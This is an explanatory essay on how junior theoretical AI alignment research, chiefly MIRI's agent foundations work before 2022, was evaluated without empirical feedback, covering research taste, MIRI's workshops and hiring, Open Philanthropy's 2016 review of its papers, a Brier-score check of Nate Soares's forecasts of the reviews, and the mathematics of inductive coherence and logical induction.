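# Judging junior theoretical AI alignment research without empirical feedback

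## Theoretical alignment research before 2022 and how research is normally judged

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Definitions often cover a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), most current work deals only with behaviour because scientists do not know whether today's systems have coherent goals.

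Before about 2022, a good part of AI alignment research was about machines more capable than people. These machines did not exist, so researchers could not study them by training a model, changing something and measuring the result. They produced definitions, theorems and arguments, and worked without empirical feedback, meaning evidence from an experiment, benchmark or working system that can show an idea to be wrong or useless. Many were junior contributors, people in their first years of alignment research, such as students, new hires and unpaid independent researchers with no track record. Someone still had to decide whose work was good, whom to fund and whom to hire.

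### What agent foundations set out to do

Much of this work belonged to agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on how an idealised agent should reason, decide and remain correctable. From 2013, the main organisation doing it was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until that year. MIRI put its research agenda online in December 2014. According to MIRI's *Revisions*, the institute named the agenda "Agent Foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish it from a newer one on machine learning.

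Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They set out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals formally, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Reliability gave rise to the most questions that anyone could work on at the time, and MIRI called this part highly reliable agent design. It had four topics:

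- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about a world that contains and computes the agent itself.
- Decision theory: how an agent should work out what would happen if it acted otherwise, when the agent is a fixed program that will in fact do only one thing.
- Logical uncertainty: what to believe about facts that follow from what one already knows but are too costly to compute, such as a distant digit of pi.
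- Vingean reflection: how to reason reliably about an agent more intelligent than oneself.

Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting with theory because they thought testing would not be enough. They cite a search algorithm that was meant to design an oscillator but instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulated circuit board with only the relevant features would never have shown this. They argued that trusting a far more capable system requires knowing exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. Work on specifying the problem could start at once, though explaining why a system would solve it had to wait for real systems.

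MIRI wanted a description of intelligence in general like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Shannon's 1950 paper described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves, with backtracking. No computer can build the whole tree, but the description made clear what practical chess programs approximate.

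*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who use the word "alignment" often disagree about which object they want to align, as well as what properties it should have. Agent foundations researchers wanted to align a future agent of unknown design, while someone who fine-tunes a language model wants to align that model. A theorem about one may be of no use for the other.

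A junior contributor to this programme typically produced a definition, a theorem, a counterexample to a colleague's conjecture, a toy model or, very often, just an argued post on an internet forum. Several of the open problems required a definition, for example of what it means for an agent to learn well when its own environment computes it. Andrew Critch, whom MIRI hired in September 2015, proved a version of Löb's theorem (a result in logic about what a system can prove about its own proofs) for reasoners with limited resources. He used it to show that programs able to read each other's source code can safely cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. One toy model was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gives up some of its payoff to model the other.

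### Five questions about a result

Someone who has to judge a piece of work like this can ask five different things about it.

1. Is it correct? Does the proof go through, does the argument hold?
2. Is it new?
3. Was it hard? Could most people with the right training have done it in a week?
4. Does it advance the stated problem, so that someone working on that problem is now better placed?
5. Does the problem matter for safe AI? This is a question about the problem statement, the claim that a certain question, put in a certain form, must be answered to make AI safe.

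The same piece of work can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Suppose a student works on logical uncertainty and invents a rule for guessing digits of pi. She proves, in forty difficult pages, that for every digit the rule's guess eventually settles on the right answer. The proof is correct, nobody has done it before, and few people could have. But the guess settles only after more steps than it would take to compute the digit directly. The problem was what to believe before one is able to do the computation, so the theorem doesn't help solve it. Suppose also that AI developers never give their systems any such rule, and that the systems learn adequate guessing habits in training. Then even a fast rule would not have made anyone safer.

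A mathematician who had never heard of alignment could check a student's proof, search the literature to see whether the result was new, and say how hard the work was. Whether the theorem helped depended on what the problem was for, and few people knew that well. Judging whether the problem mattered also required a view of how people would come to build dangerous AI, and the experts disagreed about that.

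### Where feedback comes from in other fields

To judge research, machine learning relies heavily on benchmarks, which combine a shared task, shared data and an agreed score. The practice goes back to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, which Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted for speech recognition and machine translation. The framework was partly a reaction against theory. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces it to a complaint that researchers had fallen for "the glamour of (a would-be) theory" instead of looking at performance. DARPA had the money and authority to make the framework the norm, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts, and this turned attention from grand claims about general intelligence to concrete learning problems. Benchmarks are a great help to beginners, because a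 student whose method gets the best score on a respected one has evidence that even a sceptical professor has to account for.

Benchmark results don't show whether the benchmark is worth doing well on. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports experiments in which the choice of tasks greatly changed which methods ranked highest. So machine learning researchers can quickly test progress on a stated problem, but they largely leave it to whoever picks the tasks to judge whether the problem is important.

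Any trained reader can check a mathematical proof, and mathematicians broadly agree that some problems are important. David Hilbert published a list of 23 problems in 1900, and a student who settled one of them did not have to argue that it was important. Mathematicians agree less about the importance of smaller results, and editors and senior mathematicians rely a good deal on judgement.

Philosophers judge ideas through objection and reply. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two cases in which a person has a justified true belief that most philosophers would not call knowledge. The cases cast doubt on the familiar definition of knowledge as justified true belief, without any experiment. This kind of feedback is slow, and defenders of a definition can usually revise it to handle a counterexample, but it does rule out some versions.

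Early alignment researchers could test some theoretical claims without experiments, using full proofs and counterexamples. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had a computer check their result on systems that trust other systems which reason the same way. At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, informally stated a conjecture about how an agent might use the lengths of proofs to work out what would happen if it acted differently. The conjecture was later revised, and Sam Eisenstat, who had attended the same workshop, showed that both versions were false, according to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016). A junior contributor who made a precise claim could therefore learn quite quickly that it was wrong.

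The field had no benchmark and no list of problems that outsiders agreed were important. People did raise and answer objections, mostly online, but few took part. When the funder Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, it had trouble identifying anyone clearly qualified to assess that work.

MIRI did try to grade its own progress. Each year a senior researcher forecast how much progress it would make in each area, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and later graded the outcome. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant, by then the lead of its agent foundations work, gave forecasts for five categories. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) has his grades. Three categories fell short of his forecasts, with world-models at 1 where he had expected 3, and the other two matched them. MIRI deserves credit for publishing this, and it warned that the grades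 left out its unpublished research, which had turned out to be a larger share than Garrabrant expected. Still, the scale measured how important the year's best results seemed to the person grading them, so it could show that he was too optimistic about how much his group would find, but not that he was wrong about what was important.

### Research taste, deconfusion and restatement

When no test is available, researchers rely on research taste, a trained sense of which problems and results matter that they can only partly put into words. *Research Taste*, a short entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this work appeared, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Researchers in every field use taste, but in most fields bad taste is eventually corrected because experiments fail, or because papers lead nowhere and colleagues notice.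 In early alignment theory, this correction was weak and could take many years.

MIRI used the word "deconfusion" for what good taste was supposed to find. It means making concepts clearer, so that a vague worry becomes a question one can work on. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Nate Soares, who had led the organisation since 2015, describes it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of wondering, at ten, how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. By twenty this no longer confused him, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and later mathematicians had worked out. He did not need to be a better mathematician than Cantor, since clear concepts can be taught.

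Soares calls his thoughts as a ten-year-old "rearranged confusion", and the phrase also fits some research papers, which restate a known confusion in new words or symbols without ruling anything out or making a next step possible. In the chess case, a follower of Poe might have introduced a symbol for "follows necessarily from", defined a mechanical game as one in which every move follows necessarily from the last, and derived that chess is not mechanical. The derivation would be valid, but it would only repeat Poe's mistake in notation. Shannon's tree showed that Poe's conclusion did not follow, and the obvious next step was to find ways to search less of the tree.

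That is easy to see with a century of hindsight, but when someone first posts a new definition, a restatement and a piece of deconfusion can look much the same. Both replace loose words with exact ones, and they differ mostly in what other people can later do with them. Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, one had to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. Newcomers and MIRI alike were therefore asking others to take the usefulness of their definitions partly on trust.

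### How newcomers got in

Between about 2013 and 2021, most ways into agent foundations went through MIRI or people close to it. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which he updated only lightly after 2015, Soares wrote that aspiring researchers generally had two ways to join the team. They could attend a workshop and get to know the staff in person, or they could make progress on the agenda alone and post the results. He wrote that the quickest way to start was to read the research forum, note an open problem and solve it, though he warned that the posts could be quite opaque. He recommended studying set theory, logic, computability and probability. When a reader asked in the discussion of *miri research guide* why an early version included no AI textbook, he answered that modern AI was nice to know about but not very relevant to the open problems. Later versions also recommended some machine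 learning.

The workshops were small. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists four participants at the first workshop, in November 2012, and thirteen at one in December 2013. Six introductory workshops in the summer of 2015 had nine to eleven people each. The same four MIRI researchers attended all six, and forty other people attended one each. A newcomer therefore spent three days with the people whose opinions counted most.

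The MIRI Summer Fellows programme, later called the AI Summer Fellows Program, lasted longer. MIRI ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. In 2016 it took 14 people, from undergraduates to assistant professors, for 16 days. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* describes a four-day CFAR retreat, two days on the research agenda and three days of joint research, then forecasting practice and one-to-one talks with researchers. The 2015 programme had yielded one full-time and two part-time researchers. Applications rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to over 170 for 30 places in 2018 (MIRI, 2018). There were 31 participants in 2019, and CFAR's *august newsletter* mentions that they practised letting their own research tastes direct their work some of the time. MIRI also took interns, nine of them in 2018, for about two and a half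 months each.

People who lived elsewhere could start a MIRIx group. MIRI reimbursed the expenses of local workshops, which ranged from a few friends meeting over a paper and snacks to several days' work on one problem. It sponsored 36 of these workshops in 2015. Before it ended the scheme in 2024, MIRI listed 15 groups, in cities including Canberra and Zagreb. It said openly that it used the groups to find people to hire or invite to its own workshops.

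Researchers posted their written work on LessWrong and, from 2015, on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where MIRI's researchers and collaborators made 139 posts in the first year. The AI Alignment Forum, which restricted who could post, replaced that forum after a trial launch in 2018.

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, written for MIRIx groups, told beginners to throw out the question of authority and ask what their own questions were. MIRI did not want to be the authority on what kinds of thinking people should do. The guide also told beginners to sharpen each claim until it was definitely true or false, which is good advice for getting feedback on correctness. On the value of the work, it said that progress seems very difficult to people who measure themselves by external metrics and much easier when their own taste drives them.

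But MIRI was also the main employer, and it considered research taste when hiring. In the 2018 update, Soares wrote that MIRI used to require an extremely close fit on research taste from the people it hired. He thought it could now relax this somewhat because its newer, software-based projects made it clearer where to go next. MIRI kept hiring slowly for agent foundations, generally choosing people its staff had got to know through the forums, MIRIx groups, visits and the summer programme. Garrabrant had come in this way. He attended his first MIRI workshop in May 2015, had a job there by December, and took over the yearly forecasts of its progress a little over two years later.

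## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered giving MIRI up to $1.5 million a year. To decide, it had to judge MIRI's research from outside. The work did not always fit an academic subfield, so there was no obvious set of specialists to ask. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from computer scientists, asked its own advisers to read the papers and had a staff member study the research agenda for about 100 hours. This was the most thorough evaluation of early agent foundations research by anyone outside MIRI.

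### How the review worked

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour newer staff. A large grant would have paid for more researchers, and the funder wanted to know whether one more new hire was likely to contribute anything valuable. It also wanted to avoid older work on which Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have collaborated with MIRI. It reviewed these five results:

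- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a conference paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a theorem prover, which is software for building and checking mathematical proofs.
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy that treats approximate computation as a kind of probabilistic guessing.
- *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, on giving probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relations between them.
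- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, on predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish.
- An unpublished result on "logical induction", which MIRI presented in person.

All the reviewed papers except the theorem-prover paper were about logical uncertainty. Garrabrant, still new to MIRI, was the main author of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*, and later of the paper on logical induction. Open Philanthropy was therefore judging MIRI largely by one new researcher's first year of work.

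The technical advisers were Christiano (University of California, Berkeley), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Christopher Olah (Google Brain) and Dario Amodei (OpenAI). Two of them read each of the four written papers. The funder also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Two outsiders reviewed each of the three written papers on logical uncertainty, but only one reviewed the theorem-prover paper, because people with the right background were particularly hard to find. That makes seven reviews for eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy did not explain the difference. No outsider reviewed logical induction, since MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Instead, Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's program officer for AI risk, reviewed it after hearing a presentation.

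*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints the email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained what each group would assess. The outsiders were to consider whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. Beckstead did not ask them about AI risk. He asked the advisers how much progress the results made on MIRI's own agenda, setting aside the agenda's merit, and how much additional results like these would help with AI risk. This division was sensible because it left the purpose of the theorems to people who knew the subject.

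The advisers had their own views about what the research was for. MIRI (2016) mentioned when announcing the grant that all four had recently co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed safety research much closer to existing machine learning. They knew the subject well partly because they had already decided how to work on it.

Dewey spent most of his 100 hours assessing whether MIRI's agenda was relevant to safer AI, and talked with its staff many times. After the reviews arrived, he met for a day with Beckstead, the advisers and Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, to discuss the quality and relevance of the research.

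### The theorem-prover paper

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, about programs that can replace themselves with new versions, made the best impression on technical grounds. Suppose a program installs a new version only if it has a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will approve its own successors in the same way, so the program has to trust proofs that the new version accepts. But Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, let alone that everything it proves is true. A program therefore can't simply prove that the reasoning of a successor is sound if the successor reasons exactly as it does.

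One workaround is for each version to assume slightly more than the version it approves. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that certain enormous infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. If someone can prove a statement in the successor's logic by assuming *n* of these, nested inside one another, then a program that assumes *n* + 1 can conclude that the statement is true. The chain of approvals can be as long as one likes if *n* starts large enough. Fallenstein and Kumar built this in HOL, a logic used in working theorem provers, and wrote software that produces the required proofs automatically.

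In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had previously built a system that supported such reasoning to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start a project like this immediately, and that one of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program, and they did not seem to have built a proof checker that could run inside the logic. The method might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict.

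The two advisers who reviewed the paper also respected it, but they doubted it mattered much for safety. One called it a meaningful step forward on a good model problem, in which an operating system can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. But this adviser expected practical AI systems to avoid the obstacle by judging their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, and rated the work about as promising as other safety research. The other adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising for safety than usual because they expected future systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped.

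Soares agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. He wrote that MIRI used logic because it was the simplest formal setting in which to study a reasoner that can't work out everything its beliefs imply. He also argued that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that wouldn't work, the rule probably won't work very well either. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and perhaps also about whether basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people built first. Reading the paper more carefully would not have settled either question.

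### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. It was especially tentative about the agenda's potential, and some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued well. But the advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems was crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

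Both the advisers and the outside reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The theorem-prover paper was the notable exception, and reviewers disagreed widely about Kosoy's draft. The funder also asked the advisers how much research the five results amounted to in total, and summarised their discussion by comparing the results to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

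The comparison depends a great deal on what counts as work. On its form for outside reviewers, Open Philanthropy asked how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results, and suggested answers such as that "a graduate student in my department" could make comparable progress in about a month. Such an answer estimates how long the work takes once someone has stated the problem. In an established field, a student can often take the problem from a supervisor or a textbook. MIRI's researchers did much of their work looking for a way to state the problem, and the derivation was sometimes easy after that. Soares later wrote that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. He thought Garrabrant's real achievement was noticing that good reasoning about mathematics required two separate abilities, and that the obvious ways of getting them conflicted.

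One donor to MIRI, who knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics, thought the comparison unfair for much the same reason. He found it plausible that some of the most talented of those students would produce about as much, but he thought the wording suggested a much lower standard. If he had told a bright student to work on AI safety and then left them alone for three years, he would have been delighted with something like MIRI's results. He was also unconvinced by the point about supervision, because it is easier to make quick progress in an established field than to lay the foundations of a new one, though he accepted that supervision might have made MIRI's writing clearer. Gregory Lewis was a persistent critic of MIRI within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, but even he called the comparison harsh, given how MIRI and the funder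 had selected the papers.

Still, the advisers had some reason to stress supervision. One of them found the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* complicated compared with standard approaches, and could not tell whether the problem required this or the authors didn't know the literature well enough. A supervisor from that field could have raised the question before MIRI released the paper. A new researcher at MIRI had senior colleagues, but Soares, a co-author, admitted that he and his colleagues had come to the subfield from outside. The new researcher therefore had little feedback on technique, as well as little on whether the problem mattered.

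Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI had about seven technical staff at the time, so the difference mattered a lot to people hoping to join.

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the reviewed papers. It was unsure of its assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, was generally the most optimistic about MIRI. It expected the grant to increase the number of people working on AI risk and the variety of their approaches, and it hoped that MIRI's new machine learning agenda would lead to better research. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed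 that this deserved some support. A small part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for any amount between zero and $1.5 million a year. It chose the figure it felt would most accurately signal its attitude, similar to what it expected to give strong academic researchers, though it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs. It also worried that MIRI's staff had little experience of machine learning, because its "intuition" was that safety research works best when closely tied to machine learning. Soares wrote that choosing which unresolved questions to pursue was a matter of mathematical intuition, and that the reasoning behind such intuitions was very hard to convey. After 100 hours of study and a day of discussion, both sides still relied on research taste to decide which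 problems were worth working on.

### How well Soares predicted the reviews

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked MIRI what reviews it expected. This was a good idea, because anyone who receives a harsh review can say afterward that the reviewer was bound to misunderstand. Soares replied with probabilities that a review would be "bad", "meh" or "good", but warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers.

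The outside reviewers did not use these words, so I used my own judgement to translate their comments into Soares's categories. Both outsiders who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* were unexcited but found no serious error, which is close to what Soares said he meant by "meh". Both reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* doubted parts of its argument and thought its results insignificant or only vaguely relevant, so I count these reviews as "bad". I count the review of the theorem-prover paper as "good".

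The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For each category, one takes the forecast probability and subtracts 1 if the category came true or 0 if it didn't. One then squares the differences and adds them up. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who was certain of the wrong category scores 2. For each review, the sums are:

- *Inductive Coherence*, coded "meh": (0.20 − 0)² + (0.60 − 1)² + (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.240.
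- *Asymptotic Convergence*, coded "bad": (0.35 − 1)² + (0.57 − 0)² + (0.08 − 0)² = 0.4225 + 0.3249 + 0.0064 = 0.754.
- The theorem-prover paper, coded "good": (0.25 − 0)² + (0.65 − 0)² + (0.10 − 1)² = 0.0625 + 0.4225 + 0.81 = 1.295.

| Paper | Forecast: bad / meh / good (%) | Outside reviews, as coded | Score for each review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20 / 60 / 20 | meh, meh | 0.240 |
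| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35 / 57 / 8 | bad, bad | 0.754 |
| Theorem-prover paper | 25 / 65 / 10 | good | 1.295 |

Soares's average score over the five reviews is (2 × 0.240 + 2 × 0.754 + 1.295) / 5, or about 0.66. This is barely better than the 0.67 he would have scored by giving each category one chance in three, mainly because of the theorem-prover paper. Without that paper, his average is 0.50.

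With only five reviews, the result depends heavily on how each is coded. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* listed five reasons for thinking its model not very useful, and coding that review as "bad" raises the average to 0.82. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* suspected that the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort, and coding that review as "meh" lowers the average to 0.57. The score can't show whether Soares was a good forecaster, but it is weak evidence that MIRI knew in advance how reviewers would react.

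MIRI said the content of the reviews mostly matched the predictions, and some of the predictions in Soares's written comments were accurate. For example, he expected people to complain that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored obvious simplifications from the theory of online learning, and they did. But he also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called its result incorrect, and one outsider wrote that nobody could establish its validity from the proofs as they stood. Taylor then posted clarifications. Soares expected that most outsiders wouldn't understand the theorem-prover paper and that a few would dismiss it because of Gödel. The reviewer understood it very well and explained why Gödel's theorems did not rule it out. Perhaps Soares was imagining an ordinary computer scientist, while Open Philanthropy had sought out a specialist.

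Soares made separate forecasts for the advisers. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45% chance of a "good" and a 15% chance of a "bad" for progress on MIRI's own terms. Open Philanthropy published only one adviser's review of that paper. The adviser thought it did little about the problem it was meant to address, but also thought it very possible that they had misunderstood the result. Soares gave the theorem-prover paper a 50% chance of a "good", and both advisers saw it as a step forward on MIRI's terms. He expected more "bad" than "good" ratings for both papers on importance for AI risk. He was right, in that none of the advisers' published reviews called either paper more promising than usual.

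MIRI had also told the funder that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the reviews are weak evidence about its progress. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed by 70% of papers that make real progress and 80% of papers that don't. Someone who starts with even odds that a paper makes progress, and then reads an unimpressed review, should still think the chance is 47%. If reviewers are unimpressed by only 30% of the papers that make progress, the chance falls to 27%. Soares's forecasts don't help to choose between these cases. He gave *Inductive Coherence* an 80% chance of a review that was not "good", but he could have expected that either because reviewers would miss its value or because it had little.

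Soares granted that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was very compelling on its own. MIRI cared about how the two papers related to each other, but each review covered only one paper.

### Objections to the review

MIRI's most concrete complaint was that Open Philanthropy left out the paper most likely to impress outsiders, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. Agents trying to learn one another's strategies must each start by giving some probability to what the others are really doing, and it is hard to find a large class of strategies for which this works. The paper offered such a class, and a leading conference on uncertainty in AI accepted it. Soares put the chance that outside reviewers would rate it "good" at 40% or more, higher than for any paper they did review. MIRI had submitted the paper, but Soares later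 said Open Philanthropy turned it down because it didn't meet other criteria. The rule against conflicts of interest may have been one of these, since the paper built on earlier work with Christiano.

The omission probably made MIRI look worse, but including the paper would not have changed the funder's doubts about relevance. Soares also said that he had regarded two papers on the list, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*, as a single result, and had tried to warn Beckstead that they provided little evidence about MIRI's technical ability. He believed the funder took him to mean only that the outsiders' reviews would provide little evidence. The funder then gave considerable weight to the advisers' reviews of the same papers, which surprised MIRI.

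Lewis thought MIRI's defence weakened its case, because it was worrying if experts in the relevant fields could not appreciate the work without long conversations with the people who had done it. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had spent 100 hours trying to see the value of the research. He thought the simpler explanation was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research. He wanted MIRI to turn its insights into good papers and earn the respect of other researchers before anyone gave it much more money.

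Soares replied that MIRI had thought about these problems for over a decade and had deliberately chosen ones that didn't suit universities or companies, but he admitted that he had explained them badly. Dewey had asked which failures to expect in an advanced AI system if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares had tried to answer, when he should have said at once that MIRI mostly didn't choose problems by working back from particular failures. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares discovered that he had failed to convey many ideas he thought he had explained.

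This makes the 100 hours look less decisive than Lewis suggested, since Dewey spent some of them on a misunderstanding. But it supports Lewis's practical point. If the head of the institute could not explain its choice of problems to a former collaborator who was trying hard to understand, a newcomer with a forum post was unlikely to explain theirs to a funder.

Some of MIRI's supporters thought that Open Philanthropy had measured progress by counting papers. One of the reviewers, also an adviser to Open Philanthropy, flatly denied this. He pointed to the published reviews, in which outsiders had questioned the definitions themselves. One had asked why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones for a reasoner with limited resources, and complained that its authors didn't seem to be thinking about this. The Oxford donor conceded that the reviewers had seriously considered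 whether MIRI was building a useful theory. The remaining disagreement was over how to treat a theory whose value its builders couldn't clearly express. The donor gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, and he read Open Philanthropy as suspecting that there might not be much there.

A member of MIRI's board, speaking for herself, argued for patience. She borrowed an idea from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn that a young field goes through a stage in which researchers don't yet agree on its foundations. During that stage, good ideas may spend years as half-formed intuitions that only a few colleagues share. Funders can't reliably tell these ideas from bad ones, and researchers who have to keep proving their usefulness may choose easily explained problems over important ones. She thought researchers in such a field should have secure funding and choose their own problems.

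The donor agreed that it could be a mistake to choose research for how easy it would be to explain. But he insisted that trying to explain research clearly is good for the work, because researchers often discover that they didn't understand it as well as they thought. He suspected that MIRI did too little of this. A junior researcher can follow his advice without waiting for the field to agree on anything. The board member's advice requires a funder to pay for years of work it can't assess, and gives the funder no way to choose which newcomers to fund.

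According to *Bet Payoff 1*, Lewis bet that for the next two years Open Philanthropy would report neither more confidence in MIRI's impact nor a larger grant. He lost after four months, when Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It did so largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, the one result that Open Philanthropy had not sent to an outside reviewer in 2016.

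## Two poorly reviewed papers and the logical induction result

Logical induction, the result that led Open Philanthropy to give MIRI more money, grew out of two papers that had not impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewers. Garrabrant, the main author of all three papers, had been at MIRI for only a few months when the first two came out in April 2016. Anyone who judged him by the reviews of those two would have had little reason to support him.

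### The distant digit of pi

Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking the reader for the 10^100th digit of pi, which no computer could ever reach. A sensible person would give each digit from 0 to 9 a 10% chance, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this. The definition of pi determines the digit, so the claim that it is 7 is either provable or refutable, and the theory assigns probability 1 to provable claims and 0 to refutable ones. The theory describes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from what they know. According to *Logical Induction* (2016), people have been pointing out this problem since at least 1950.

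The same difficulty arises with computer programs. A programmer may want to know which of two programs will finish first on a given dataset without running both. The answer is already fixed, but the programmer still needs a reasonable guess.

### Respecting logic before finding a proof

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) starts from a standard called coherence. Probabilities are coherent if every theorem gets probability 1, and if the probability that either of two incompatible statements is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. No program can produce coherent probabilities for all the statements of arithmetic. Abram Demski, one of the co-authors, had therefore proposed in 2012 a program that keeps revising its probabilities and becomes coherent in the limit. But convergence to coherence requires very little of the program at any particular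 time. The program could give a theorem any probability until it found the proof, and switch to 1 only then, when a guess was no longer needed.

Garrabrant and his co-authors wanted the program to notice patterns earlier. Write M_n(φ) for the probability that a program M gives to the statement φ in round n. Call a sequence of statements φ_1, φ_2, … quickly computable if some program can write down the nth one in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Writing the statements down may be easy even if proving them is very hard. M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

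- M_n(⊥) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction.
- M_n(φ_n) settles on some value whenever the sequence is quickly computable and each statement provably implies the next.
- M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for every n, one can prove that exactly one of the three statements is true.

In each condition the round and the statement have the same number, so M has to be about right on the nth statement by round n, even if the proof would take far longer to find. For example, suppose a fast program prints only theorems. In the third condition, let φ_n be the nth theorem it prints, and let ψ_n and χ_n both be contradictions. The contradictions' probabilities tend to 0, so M's probability for the nth theorem must tend to 1, however long the proofs are.

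Suppose at most one statement in an infinite list φ_1, φ_2, … can be true, and let ψ_n be the statement that one of the first n is true. Each ψ_n implies the next, so by the condition about implication, the probability of ψ_n converges as n grows. For large n, adding φ_n to the first n − 1 statements therefore barely changes the probability that one of them is true, so the probability of φ_n must shrink to 0.

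None of this gives the right answer about pi. Exactly one of the ten claims about the 10^n-th digit is true, so M's ten probabilities will add up to about 100%. But 91% for a 7 and 1% for each other digit also add up to 100%, and the definition allows this. Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out this limitation in their conclusion.

The two outside reviewers did not object to the mathematics. One asked why anyone should care about sequences in which each statement implies the next. The result about rivals gives a reason within the theory, but the reviewer wanted to know how the condition would help someone make a decision. The reviewer also noted that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, and suspected that a user who stopped it early couldn't tell how close its probabilities were to their final values. The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible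 probabilities and earlier algorithms didn't.

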